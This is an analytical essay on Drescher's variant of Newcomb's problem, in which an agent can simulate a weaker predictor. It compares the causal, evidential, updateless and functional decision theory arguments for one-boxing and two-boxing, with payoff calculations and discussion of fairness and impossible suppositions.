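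In this case the predictor may even know that the agent will one-box while treating it as a two-boxer. Rummens and Cuypers describe a predictor in the same position, which gives a default answer when it can find no correct one. It can foresee that the default will be false but cannot correct it, because the chooser would falsify the corrected answer too. Here, the predictor would have to correct its forecast by filling the large box, and the agent would then take both boxes.

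### Predicting without simulating

Even if the agent doesn't try to diagonalise, its calculations might be too long for the predictor to follow. Lewis and Richardson assume that the more the chooser calculates, the more the predictor has to calculate. This is true if the predictor simulates the chooser step by step, but it is often possible to prove what a program will return without running it.

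Suppose a program starts with a total of 0, adds 2 to it 10^100 times, and then returns 1 if the total is even and 2 if it is odd. A computer that made a billion billion additions per second would need 10^82 seconds to run it, far longer than the age of the universe. But the total starts even, and adding 2 keeps it even, so the program returns 1. This proof is just as short if the program makes 10^1000 additions.

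A second example is closer to Drescher's agent. Suppose a program takes 10^100 steps to work out whether a box is full, then returns 2 if the box is full and 2 if it is empty. Anyone who reads those two instructions can tell what the program will return without knowing anything about the box, as long as the calculation ends.

Drescher's predictor reasons this way, and so does the predictor in the losing case of LaVictoire's post, *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*. In both cases the predictor and the agent finish their calculations. Lewis and Richardson were right that this would be contradictory if the agent defied every prediction, but there is no contradiction if it two-boxes whatever the prediction is.

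Not every program has such a shortcut. If an agent chose between one-boxing and two-boxing by the last digit of a very long calculation with no known pattern, a weaker predictor could probably do no better than guess. So the predictor's accuracy depends on how the agent decides, not only on how much computing power each has.

*Newcomb's Hidden Regress* (Maitzen and Wilson, 2003) makes a different charge of incoherence, against Newcomb's problem in general. The predictor has predicted how many boxes the chooser will take in certain circumstances. Those circumstances include the chooser's belief that the predictor has predicted how many boxes the chooser will take in those circumstances, and so on. Maitzen and Wilson conclude that a full description would be infinitely long, and that nobody can understand the problem. If they are right, the same objection applies to Drescher's variant. But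 Slepnev wrote the ordinary problem as two short programs, one of which runs the other. The description can refer to the agent's program by its code, so it doesn't have to spell out an endless series of beliefs about beliefs.

### Being right in the first round

The researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Abram Demski disagreed about whether a much weaker predictor can be right the first time it meets an agent. Kosoy studies agents that learn from experience, and such an agent can learn that one-boxing earns more money if it meets the same predictor many times. Demski wanted to know what happens without that experience. He proposed letting both parties read each other's source code and think for a while before the first round. The agent would still have far more computing power, but the predictor would be a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves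 them as it runs. It could learn from calculations about similar cases and would probably be right even in the first round. If it were, an agent that one-boxes would get more money in that round than one that two-boxes.

Kosoy replied that it makes no sense to assume both that the agent is much more powerful and that the predictor is likely to be right at the start, because the agent could diagonalise and make sure the predictor was wrong. Demski agreed that the agent could do this and would then be unpredictable, but it could also refrain. In this problem the agent has no particular motive to diagonalise, so the predictor has no reason to expect it to.

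Demski has the better argument on whether a weaker predictor can be right about a stronger agent. Greater computing power lets the agent diagonalise but doesn't make it do so, and the example of the long program with an easy proof shows how the predictor can be right.

Kosoy also asked a harder question, which is how the agent would *know* that the predictor gets the first round right. Kosoy thought the agent has to learn this, perhaps by meeting many predictors one after another. It would then also learn to act as though one-boxing caused predictors to fill the box. Demski proposed that the agent could learn from its own reasoning about smaller problems of the same type. The disagreement matters because an agent has no reason to make itself predictable unless it expects the predictor to respond. Demski accepts that if the predictor's first guess is random or fixed in advance, two-boxing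 makes sense for an agent that cares mainly about the first round.

### A fooled predictor and a foreseeing one

The word "exploiting" covers two situations with very different payoffs when applied to an agent that simulates the predictor and then takes both boxes.

If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to one-box, it fills the large box, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000, which is $1,000 more than a one-boxer gets. This might happen if the predictor wrongly believed that every UDT agent one-boxes. If the predictor foresees that the agent will two-box, it leaves the large box empty, and the agent gets $1,000, which is $999,000 less than a correctly predicted one-boxer gets. Two-boxing is then the best choice given the empty box, but the agent hasn't exploited the predictor.

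In Drescher's problem, the predictor foresees the agent's choice. An argument that a clever agent could get $1,001,000 changes the problem, because it assumes that the predictor makes a mistake.

Randomising doesn't remove this difference. Suppose that the agent one-boxes with probability q, using a source of chance that the predictor cannot observe. If the large box is full, the agent gets on average

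$1,001,000 − q × $1,000,

and if it is empty, the agent gets on average

(1 − q) × $1,000.

An agent that fools the predictor by flipping a fair coin gets an average of $1,000,500 if the box is full and $500 if it is empty. In either case, two-boxing outright would get it $500 more on average, because once the contents are settled, randomising only makes the agent leave $1,000 behind some of the time.

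An agent that chooses by tossing a coin can prevent the predictor from foreseeing its choice. Suppose the predictor expects one-boxing with probability r, however the coin lands. It is then right with probability r when the agent one-boxes and 1 − r when the agent two-boxes, and these cannot both be above one half. Wolpert and Benford prove the corresponding result. If the predictor is more than 50% accurate, and equally accurate about both acts, the agent's choice can be independent of the prediction only if the agent always makes the same choice. Kosoy makes the related point that a perfect predictor needs either an agent that doesn't randomise or access to the agent's random bits.

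Whether an agent gains by making itself unpredictable depends on what the predictor does when it is unsure. If it fills the large box only when it is certain of one-boxing, an agent that tosses a fair coin gets $500 on average, half of what a plain two-boxer gets. If it fills the box whenever one-boxing is more likely than not, an agent that one-boxes with probability 0.51 finds the box full and averages $1,000,490, slightly more than a reliable one-boxer. Kosoy also mentions a predictor that responds to the probability itself. If such a predictor fills the box with probability q, the agent averages

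q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000,

which is highest when q is 1. Against that predictor, the best the agent can do is to one-box every time.

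## The case for taking both boxes

Defenders of two-boxing accept that one-boxers usually leave with more money. But they argue that an agent facing the boxes can only choose between the sums available, and that taking both boxes always gets the larger one. Drescher's variant strengthens this argument because the agent knows what those sums are.

### Choosing when the contents are known

In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, two-boxing dominates one-boxing, meaning that it does better whatever the large box contains. One-boxers answer that the box is much more likely to be full if the agent one-boxes. Drescher's agent cannot give this answer, because once it has calculated that the large box is empty, it knows that two-boxing yields $1,000 and one-boxing yields nothing.

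In discussing the ordinary problem, two-boxers sometimes imagine a friend who can see into the large box and wants the agent to get as much money as possible. Whatever the friend sees, they will advise taking both boxes. The agent knows this without asking, so it seems perverse to do anything else. Drescher's agent doesn't need the friend, since it has worked out what the friend would see.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill turns this thought into a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs. If decision-makers are certain what state the world is in and what each option would yield, they should take the option that yields the most. MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory has to respect this principle, and that FDT violates it.

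In his example, Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if they take it, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulated agent took Right. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, and it left a note saying that it had predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will respond to the choice. CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent takes Left, because a policy of taking Left saves $100 in nearly every case and leads to death only when the predictor is wrong. MacAskill objects that an agent who can see the bomb knows that this is one of the cases in which Left is fatal.

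An agent that calculates that the large box is empty and then one-boxes makes the same kind of choice, though it loses only $1,000. It gives up money it could certainly have because of how things would have gone if the predictor had expected something else. The proof-based agent's doubts about the predictor's axioms may give it another reason to two-box, but this argument applies even if the agent trusts the predictor completely.

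### "Why aren't you rich?"

The best-known objection to two-boxing is that supposedly rational two-boxers end up with $1,000 while one-boxers get $1,000,000. CDT therefore seems to recommend a choice that everyone can see in advance will leave people worse off.

Causal decision theorists reply that the comparison is unfair because one-boxers and two-boxers have different amounts of money available to them. In Dmitri Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, Chloe, who took both boxes, makes this reply to Erica, who took one. Erica could have had $1,001,000 and left $1,000 behind, while Chloe took all of the $1,000 available to her. Erica ended up $999,000 ahead because the predictor put $1,000,000 more in her large box, while Chloe gained $1,000 by taking both. On this view, only the $1,000 reflects how well either of them chose, and Erica made a mistake even though the predictor rewarded her for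 being the sort of person who one-boxes.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a problem can reward a bad way of deciding. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", whose followers take whichever option comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could give a fortune to exactly those people, but that would be no reason to adopt the theory. Alphabetical decision theory does badly on almost every other problem, which is independent evidence against it. Saying that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality assumes that one-boxing is irrational, which is the point in dispute. They add that Newcomb's predictor gives the million to anyone who predictably one-boxes, however they reach that decision.

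David Lewis, himself a two-boxer, argued in *Why Ain'cha Rich* (1981) that in a problem like Newcomb's, a predictor can enrich people who act against CDT but not people who act against EDT. Suppose a predictor convincingly announces that it has already set aside a million for anyone who will make a choice that EDT condemns. Making that choice would then be excellent news, so EDT would recommend it.

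Lewis's argument depends on the chooser not knowing what is in the box. Chloe reminds Erica of an earlier game in which both boxes were transparent. In that game, EDT also recommends taking both boxes, and people who take one end up richer than EDT's followers. The same is true in Drescher's variant, where the agent has calculated the contents. So an evidential decision theorist who asks why CDT's followers aren't richer here must answer the same question about EDT's. Those who would take one box even if they knew the contents, such as defenders of FDT, can still use the question against CDT.

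### Schwarz's criticism of FDT

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He describes a blackmail victim who can escape ruin with a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the victim is certain never to face such a situation again. If the blackmailer is reliable enough, an FDT agent refuses to pay, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, since the victim is already being blackmailed: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." Likewise, an agent that has found the large box empty cannot choose to have found it full.

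Schwarz also questions whether FDT agents do better than CDT agents, because the answer depends on what one compares. Whether the box in view is full or empty, a CDT agent leaves with $1,000 more than an FDT agent that one-boxes. FDT agents do better on average only because they face a full box more often. Schwarz grants that this average would matter to an engineer deciding what kind of agent to build. But he prefers to test a decision theory by asking how well its choices turn out across a wide range of problems, however those problems came about. He admits that he cannot prove that this is the right test.

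One reader objected that if the predictor is perfect, a CDT agent never sees a full box, so the situations in which it gets $1,001,000 are impossible. Schwarz replied that the predictors in these examples can make mistakes. That reply helps less in Drescher's problem, where the predictor foresees the choice correctly and a two-boxer always finds the large box empty. The two-boxer has to rely on the claim that, with the box empty, taking it alone *would* have brought nothing. Schwarz thinks this is how we ordinarily understand "would". If someone points at an empty box and asks what you would get by taking only that one, the natural answer is an empty box.

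FDT instead requires the agent to suppose that its decision function returns something other than what it does return, which is mathematically false. Schwarz points out that there is no good theory of how to reason from such suppositions. When mathematicians assume something false, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the large box would both be empty and contain a million. Spurious proofs cause the same difficulty for proof-based agents. The difficulty is particularly awkward in Drescher's problem, where the agent already has a proof of the prediction. A defender of FDT has to explain why the agent should set that proof aside when it supposes that it one-boxes.

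This shows only that the alternative is unfinished, not that two-boxing is right. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what a decision theory is for. MacAskill notes that one can evaluate acts, characters, dispositions or rules, and that Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear which of these FDT is meant to judge. The best rule to have can require some acts that are not the best. In the exchange over *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, one side holds that decision theories are about which decisions are sensible, not about which dispositions to have or how to program an AI. A critic replies that this wins the argument by definition. Adam Bales, in *Richness and rationality*, concludes that the question about riches cannot settle whether CDT is correct, and leaves the two sides in deadlock.

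The two-boxer's argument about the act seems to me sound on its own terms, but it doesn't answer Drescher's complaint, which was about the agent and its extra computing power. Even if the agent always chooses the best available act, one can still ask why a more capable agent should keep ending up with worse options.

### Whether the problem is fair

One answer is that the problem is unfair, so doing badly in it doesn't count against an agent. A problem is fair here if its payoffs depend only on what the agent does or would do in it, not on how the agent decides. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the agent's beliefs must be accurate. They think FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem they have been able to construct. The alphabetical predictor's game is unfair by this definition, and the ordinary Newcomb's problem is fair.

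The definition is informal, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge a difficulty with it. Suppose someone keeps a copy of a particular FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The penalty depends only on acts, yet that agent always suffers it, while agents that follow other theories may escape it. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be fairer to test a CDT agent against a copy of itself, but they have no general method for making such substitutions.

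Causal decision theorists also have a reason to reject the definition. As Schwarz says, they can insist that even the ordinary Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff depends not only on the act but also on the contents of the large box, which the agent can't control.

Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, describes a reversed case called Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same, but the predictor has put a million in the large one only if it expects the agent to two-box *in the original Newcomb's problem*. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. Those who would two-box in the original problem get $1,001,000, and those who would one-box get $1,000. Schwarz sees no reason to call this less fair than the original, since each predictor favours people with a certain disposition. Yudkowsky and Soares do have a reason, since Newcomb's Revenge punishes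 an agent for what it would do in a different problem. Schwarz answers that this standard of fairness suits FDT and has no independent support.

Drescher's variant raises a further doubt about fairness, even for people who think the ordinary problem is fair. Chris Leong raised it on LessWrong in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*. The ordinary predictor responds only to the decision, but a predictor with little computing power can foresee the decision only if the agent's algorithm is simple enough. How the agent decides therefore seems to affect its payoff.

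If the predictor fills the large box only when it has established that the agent will one-box, two agents can both one-box and receive different payoffs. Suppose one agent reasons briefly and in general terms that it should take one box. The predictor can follow this reasoning, so it fills the box, and the agent gets $1,000,000. The other agent simulates the predictor, feeds the result into a long calculation with no known shortcut, and happens to one-box too. The predictor cannot tell what this agent will do, so it leaves the box empty, and the agent gets nothing.

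This departs from the definition of fairness, but only mildly. The alphabetical predictor pays for only one way of deciding, while this predictor pays for any way of deciding to one-box that it can follow. The predictor can still follow the decision of an agent that simulates it, if the agent then one-boxes *whatever the simulation shows*.

The unfairness also does not explain why Drescher's agent gets only $1,000. The agent two-boxes, the predictor correctly foresees this, and the agent receives what any correctly predicted two-boxer receives. An agent that two-boxed without simulating anything would get the same amount. Unfairness would excuse the result of an agent that one-boxed for reasons too complicated for the predictor to follow, but Drescher's agent does not one-box.

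Replies to Leong were divided. One contributor had defined three roughly equivalent classes of fair problems for UDT, but none for ordinary programs without oracles, and agreed that Drescher's problem did not seem fair in spirit. A second contributor asked why anyone would want a definition that excludes it, thought a decision theory could probably handle it without doing worse elsewhere, and suspected that calling it unfair was a way to avoid solving it. Leong's intuition was that doing well here would mean doing badly on other problems. The second contributor replied that if one theory did well on problems like Drescher's and another did well on the rest, one could combine them into a theory that identifies the problem and then chooses which of the two to use. That works only if identifying the problem doesn't make the agent too complicated for the predictor to follow.

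### From a long sequence to a single encounter

Another reply to Leong defends the problem's fairness by considering a long sequence of instances of Drescher's problem. The agent and the predictor have more computing power in each later instance, enough to simulate all the earlier ones, so both know what happened in them. If the agent keeps to a certain policy, a predictor that is a logical inductor will eventually learn that policy, whatever the agent's source code looks like. In the long run, the payoffs then depend only on the policy, which makes the problem fair.

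The important word in this reply is "eventually". Suppose an agent one-boxes every time, and the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty in k of the first N instances, before it has learned the pattern. The agent's average payoff is

(1 − k/N) × $1,000,000.

If k stays fixed while N grows, the average approaches $1,000,000, and it no longer matters how hard the agent's code was to understand. In a single encounter N is 1, and the agent gets either $1,000,000 or nothing. The result depends on how the predictor judges the agent without a record to learn from, and so possibly on how the agent decides. The reply shows that the sequence is fair in the long run, but not that each instance is. Even in a long sequence, an agent that cares little about later rounds may prefer the extra $1,000 now.

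Demski proposes that the predictor learns before the first round by calculating what the agent does in smaller problems of the same kind. This could extend the reply to a single encounter by treating it as the latest in a series of calculated ones. It would help an agent that behaves the same way throughout. But an agent that two-boxes in all the smaller problems and one-boxes only in this one would get nothing, because the predictor extrapolates from the smaller problems, expects two-boxing and leaves the large box empty. The agent would get nothing even though it makes the same choice here as a consistent one-boxer.

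In that case the payoff depends on what the agent would do in *other* problems, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares object to in cases like Newcomb's Revenge. But the predictor in Newcomb's Revenge aims to reward people for a disposition that is irrelevant to their present choice, while this one uses smaller problems as evidence about that choice and has merely drawn the wrong conclusion. So the reply applies to a single encounter only for agents whose behaviour in similar cases is good evidence of what they will do now. For other agents the problem remains unfair by the strict definition, though they could avoid the difficulty by being more consistent.

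A causal decision theorist doesn't have to take a side on whether the problem is fair. Fairness affects whether the payoffs are a good way to judge decision theories. It doesn't change what is in the boxes, and if the large box is empty, two-boxing still pays $1,000 more.

### What two-boxers concede

Two-boxers concede that an agent that knows about the problem before the prediction should commit to one-boxing, if it can do so in a way that the predictor will see. Schwarz calls this uncontroversial. Even CDT recommends it, because a commitment made at that point *causes* the predictor to fill the box. If the commitment is certain to work, a CDT agent that otherwise expects $1,000 should be willing to pay up to $999,000 for it. If the predictor can't see the commitment, the agent may have bound itself to take only an empty box, and would get nothing instead of $1,000.

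Schwarz denies that this makes one-boxing a rational decision. He describes binding oneself as turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without reconsidering it. The agent later one-boxes without deciding to. A rational agent might therefore end up one-boxing, even though no agent can rationally decide to one-box.

Soares and Fallenstein show that this concession is narrow, because a CDT agent has a reason to commit itself only if the commitment can causally affect the prediction. In their example, a blackmailer already has a copy of the agent's original source code and uses it to predict whether the agent would pay $100 million to prevent $150 million of damage. The agent can still modify itself to refuse. If it did, the blackmailer could predict the modification from the original code and would leave the agent alone. But a CDT agent regards the copy's behaviour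 as independent of its own, so it sees no benefit in the modification. If it is sure that the copy would not modify itself, it would even pay $49 million to avoid being changed, since it expects to be blackmailed anyway and would rather lose $100 million than $150 million. Drescher's predictor also relies on what it knows of the agent's decision theory. If it acquired that knowledge before the agent could commit itself, a CDT agent would see no reason to commit to one-boxing, just as it sees no reason to one-box once the prediction has been made.

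## The case for one box: choose the policy before computing the prediction

Two-boxers agree that the agent should bind itself to one-boxing if it gets the chance before the prediction. Defenders of UDT and FDT think this binding is unnecessary. On their view, the agent can treat the prediction as still open, work out which policy for responding to it has the best results overall, and follow that policy once it knows the prediction. By this standard, the agent should one-box even if it has calculated what is in the large box.

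Soares and Fallenstein give a general reason for choosing a policy first. Taking the best act given each observation is itself a policy, so an agent that chooses among policies can always do that. It can also choose a policy that sometimes calls for a different act, which an agent that always takes the best act given its observation can't do. So whenever the two agents choose differently, the one that chooses a policy does better on average across everything it might have observed. Schwarz, for one, denies that this average is the right test of a decision.

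### The prediction as an observation

To apply this to Drescher's problem, one can treat seeing the simulation's result like looking into the large box. The agent sees either "one box" or "two boxes", and its policy specifies what it does in each case.

Slepnev's *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT*, posted on LessWrong in 2014 under the name cousin_it, had proposed a suitable framework, which represents a decision problem as a one-player game drawn as a tree. Chance picks the next branch at some points in the tree, and the player picks it at others. Points that the player can't tell apart form an information set, and the player has to follow the same rule at all of them. The solution is the strategy with the highest expected payoff over the whole tree. The player never has to estimate the probability of being at one point in an information set rather than another.

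A commenter on the post, lackofcheese, drew Drescher's problem in this form. The agent has two information sets, one for each possible prediction, and therefore four policies if it doesn't randomise. If the predictor is right about agents that always do the same thing, the payoffs of the first two policies are easy to work out. For the other two, lackofcheese introduced two unknowns:

- x is the probability that the predictor forecasts one-boxing if the agent's policy is to match the prediction;
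- y is the probability that the predictor forecasts one-boxing if the agent's policy is to do the opposite.

| Policy | Act if the prediction is "one box" | Act if the prediction is "two boxes" | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | one-box | one-box | $1,000,000 |
| Always two-box | two-box | two-box | $1,000 |
| Match the prediction | one-box | two-box | $1,000,000x + $1,000(1 − x) |
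| Do the opposite | two-box | one-box | $1,001,000y |

The last two payoffs are expected values. Matching the prediction yields either $1,000,000 or $1,000, and doing the opposite yields either $1,001,000 or nothing.

lackofcheese guessed that Drescher's problem is most naturally read with x = y = 0. The four policies then pay $1,000,000, $1,000, $1,000 and $0, and always one-boxing is the best by $999,000.

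The result doesn't depend much on these values. The payoff from matching is $1,000 + $999,000x, which reaches $1,000,000 only if x is 1, so matching can tie with always one-boxing but never beat it. Doing the opposite is better than always one-boxing only if

1,001,000y > 1,000,000, or y > 1000/1001 ≈ 0.999.

The predictor would have to wrongly expect such an agent to one-box more than 99.9% of the time.

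Choosing from the table also avoids the problem Drescher complained about, that extra computing power makes the agent poorer. An agent that can't work out the prediction has only the two policies that ignore it, while an agent that can simulate the predictor has all four. Adding options can't lower the value of the best one, so being able to simulate can't leave an agent that chooses from this table worse off, as long as the predictor still recognises an agent that always one-boxes.

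### What x and y depend on

The predictor's accuracy doesn't determine x, because either forecast comes true if the agent matches it. In the comments, lackofcheese suggested that the outcome would then depend on how the predictor searches for proofs, and proposed a rule under which the predictor looks only for a proof that the agent one-boxes and fills the large box if and only if it finds one.

Under this rule, a matching agent should get the million. The predictor can prove that if it finds a proof that the agent one-boxes, it will fill the box and the agent will then one-box. It can therefore prove that if the statement "the agent one-boxes" is provable, the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove the statement itself, provided that its limit on proof length is high enough, so x is 1.

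A predictor with the reverse rule looks for a proof of *two-boxing* and fills the box unless it finds one. By the same argument, it finds a proof that the matching agent two-boxes, so x is 0. Both predictors are correct about this agent, but it gets $1,000,000 from the first and $1,000 from the second.

The reversed rule also changes y. If the predictor proved that a contrary agent two-boxes, it would leave the box empty and the agent would one-box, making the proof's conclusion false. A predictor with sound axioms therefore finds no such proof, so it fills the box. The agent then takes both boxes for $1,001,000, so y is 1. Always one-boxing is the best policy only if the predictor leaves the box empty when it can't establish what the agent will do. cousin_it thought the predictor should do this, but called this part of the problem underspecified.

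He also suggested restating Drescher's problem to follow the transparent-box version, where the predictor considers only what the agent would do on finding the large box full. A matching agent would one-box, so x is 1, and a contrary agent would two-box, so y is 0.

This restatement makes one-boxing easier to defend, because matching now pays as much as always one-boxing. The agent needs to leave the small box behind only when it finds $1 million in the large one. If x is 0, it must also be willing to take an empty box and leave $1,000 behind. That willingness is the only difference between the two policies, and it is worth $999,000.

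If the predictor never makes a mistake, an agent that always one-boxes never faces an empty box. But suppose the predictor wrongly expects two-boxing from 1% of such agents. An agent with this policy then gets nothing in one case in a hundred, when it could have had $1,000 by taking both boxes. Its willingness to take the empty box therefore costs it $10 on average. MacAskill's objection applies only to those cases, in which the agent knows that its policy will bring it nothing.

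### Depending on a decision without simulating it

The payoffs in the table assume that the prediction would be different if the agent had a different policy. A critic can object that the predictor has already finished its short argument, so nothing the agent does will change the conclusion. FDT offers a reason to treat the prediction as dependent on the choice anyway.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, the predictor bases its forecast on the properties of some representation of the agent, which can be a computer simulation, a mental model or notes on scratch paper. It doesn't have to run the agent's program. An imperfect representation weakens the link between forecast and act but doesn't remove it. A coincidence creates no such link. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would have left the one in Tokyo pink.

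Soares describes a weaker predictor, Omicron, the little sister of Omega, the powerful predictor in many of these problems. Omicron can foresee whether a person will one-box if they treat Newcomb's problem as a simple question about money, but not what picture they will draw if asked, because that depends on countless details of their mind. Soares therefore distinguishes a person from their decision algorithm, the much smaller part that settles such questions about money. Omicron works through this algorithm in her reasoning, without having a copy of the whole person in her mind.

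He compares this to two calculations of different lengths. One person uses a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1331. Later, another person checks whether 1331 is prime, which requires testing division by 7. Both calculations depend on the result of that shared step, even though the longer one didn't cause the shorter one's result and the shorter one doesn't contain the longer.

Drescher's agent and predictor can be related in the same way. The predictor can't repeat the agent's full calculation. But if the agent one-boxes because always one-boxing is the best policy in the table, that reasoning is only a few lines long, and the predictor can follow it. If the choice depended on a long calculation with no shortcut, an FDT agent would have much less reason to think that the prediction depended on its decision.

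### Supposing something other than what one knows

Even if the prediction depends on the decision function in this way, Drescher's agent knows the prediction, so it assigns each possible prediction a probability of 0 or 1, and conditioning on an act can't change those probabilities.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's formal version of FDT, the agent evaluates one-boxing by setting the output of its decision function to "one-box" and recalculating whatever depends on that output, rather than by using probabilities conditional on the act. If the prediction depends on the output, the agent recalculates it too, even if the agent was certain of the old value.

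They use this to answer a common objection to FDT in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. The objection is that an FDT agent can foresee that it will one-box, so it is nearly sure that the large box is full and should take both. They reply that the agent's confidence depends on its decision function returning "one-box", so it can't keep that confidence while supposing that the function returns "two-box".

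An FDT agent's model has one variable for what its function returns on seeing a full box and another for what it returns on seeing an empty one. When the agent sees a full box, it sets the first variable, but it doesn't hold the contents of the box fixed while comparing the possible outputs.

This also gives FDT a reply to the principle of Guaranteed Payoffs. Soares denies that such an agent turns down money it could certainly have. If the predictor reasons correctly, no agent ever one-boxes with an empty box or two-boxes with a full one, so neither combination should count as a possibility. Of the two that remain, one-boxing with a full box is better. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about dominance. Two-boxing dominates if one varies the act and holds the prediction fixed, but not if one varies the output of the decision function along with everything that depends on it. Since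 each theory has its own notion of dominance, they think one can't use dominance to choose between the theories.

Soares imagines that you are offered either a cookie or a bonk on the head, and told that you are going to choose the bonk. The cookie looks better, but taking it would make the statement false, and the offer doesn't specify what would happen then. An agent that has calculated that the predictor expects two-boxing, and then considers one-boxing, is in a similarly odd position. One-boxing would contradict the assumption that the predictor is right. In Drescher's problem, though, the rules specify that a correct predictor fills the box for a one-boxer.

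Real predictors make mistakes, so the contradiction is never complete. Soares deals with this by dividing the problem into two cases. Suppose the predictor reasons correctly with probability 0.98 and otherwise tosses a fair coin, which makes it right 99% of the time. In the coin-toss case, everyone agrees that two-boxing is better by $1,000, which contributes 0.02 × $1,000 = $20 to the average. If the predictor reasons correctly, one-boxing is better by $999,000 according to FDT, which contributes 0.98 × $999,000 = $979,020. One-boxing is therefore better on average by $979,000. A causal decision theorist can add up the cases in the same way, but thinks two-boxing is better by $1,000 in both. So the two theories disagree only about what to suppose when the predictor has reasoned correctly.

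Soares accepts that critics may find FDT's suppositions crazy. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a traveller who is already in town has to think, "If I didn't pay, I would be dying in the desert." Drescher's agent has to think, "If I took one box, I would have calculated something else." The second thought is stranger because the traveller's being in town could have been otherwise, while mathematics determines the result of running a given program on a given input.

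Yudkowsky and Soares regard the lack of a theory of such impossible suppositions as a technical problem rather than a philosophical one. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably contradictory. An agent also needs only a small part of a general theory, enough to judge how a predictor's forecast would change if the agent's own function had a different output. People seem to do this fairly well when they notice that someone is predicting them.

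The comparison with mathematicians is less helpful for Drescher's agent than for most agents. A mathematician can suppose a conjecture is false because its truth is still unknown, but Drescher's agent already has a proof of the prediction. To suppose a different prediction, the agent would have to reject some steps of that proof, and FDT has no rule for choosing which ones.

The agent could try to avoid impossible suppositions by comparing decision functions instead of outputs. It would ask how well it would do if it had some other function, and then imitate the best one. Yudkowsky and Soares considered this and found the same difficulty. The predictor forecasts the function the agent actually has. For the comparison to favour one-boxing, the agent must imagine the predictor forecasting that function as if it behaved like the better one, which is again impossible.

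### Seeing and computing

Drescher's agent follows UDT but still doesn't one-box, because it never gets to choose from the table of four policies.

In Dai's theory, a policy responds only to the agent's memories and sensory data. Drescher's agent sees the same closed boxes whatever the predictor has forecast, so it has only one possible input and only two policies, one-boxing and two-boxing. If it compared them before deducing the prediction, it would value one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,000. But it compares them using everything it can deduce, including that the box is empty, so it values one-boxing at $0 and two-boxing at $1,000.

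So the agent is updateless about what it sees but not about what it computes. To get the million, it has to treat the result of its simulation as an input to its policy and evaluate the policies using the beliefs it had before it ran the simulation. The first change adds the missing policies to its list, but it isn't enough by itself. If the agent considers all four policies only after deducing that the box is empty, the two that call for one-boxing in that case look worth nothing and the two that call for two-boxing look worth $1,000, so it still two-boxes.

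*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* gives an argument for extending updatelessness in this way. An agent would benefit from making commitments as soon as it exists, but it can't think through every possible commitment at once. Instead, it can make them retroactively by acting as its earlier self would have wanted. If it defers to that earlier self's beliefs about the world, it seems natural to defer to its beliefs about logic too. The post attributes this deference about logic to Dai's own UDT. If that reading is right, Drescher's agent follows a version of UDT that leaves out this part of the original.

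Choosing the policy first is harder to justify for logic than for ordinary facts. In counterfactual mugging, another standard problem for updateless theories, a predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays even after it has seen tails. Paying makes sense to the agent because the coin could have landed heads.

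Now suppose the predictor uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, and the agent has enough computing power to work the digit out. cousin_it thought paying was probably still right, but that the game tree lacked the detail to show it. lackofcheese drew a tree for this case too, with a probability of one half for each possible result. cousin_it agreed that this tree gave the right answer but objected that one of its two branches was logically impossible. If the digit is 8, it is unclear what happens in the branch where it is 7. For example, one can't simply assume that a second method of calculating the digit would also give 7 there.

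He had left Drescher's problem out of his framework for the same reason, since that problem is about uncertainty over logical facts. The table has the same gap. The predictor's program has only one output, so at least one of the two information sets is a situation that can't arise, and x and y are probabilities of something that is either certain or impossible. lackofcheese conceded that a diagram doesn't explain why it should be drawn one way rather than another, but defended this one with the reasoning behind timeless decision theory, the forerunner of FDT. The table therefore shows what the agent should do if it is right to treat the prediction as varying with the agent's policy. A bounded agent would also need some early state of belief from which to choose, a problem Demski takes up in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017).

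### "I may be the simulated copy"

Another defence of one-boxing works even within CDT and needs no impossible suppositions. If the predictor forecasts the choice by running a detailed simulation of the agent, the simulated agent faces what looks like the same choice. An agent in front of the boxes then can't be sure it is the real one. If it is the simulated one, its choice *causes* the predictor to fill the large box or leave it empty.

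Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, work out what this uncertainty is worth. Let p be the agent's probability that it is in the simulation, and suppose that a simulated agent cares about the money the real one will get. If it is simulated, one-boxing gains $1,000,000. If it is real, one-boxing loses $1,000. The expected advantage of one-boxing is

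p × $1,000,000 − (1 − p) × $1,000.

When p is one half, this is $499,500. The formula is positive whenever p is greater than 1/1001, so a suspicion of about 0.1% is enough.

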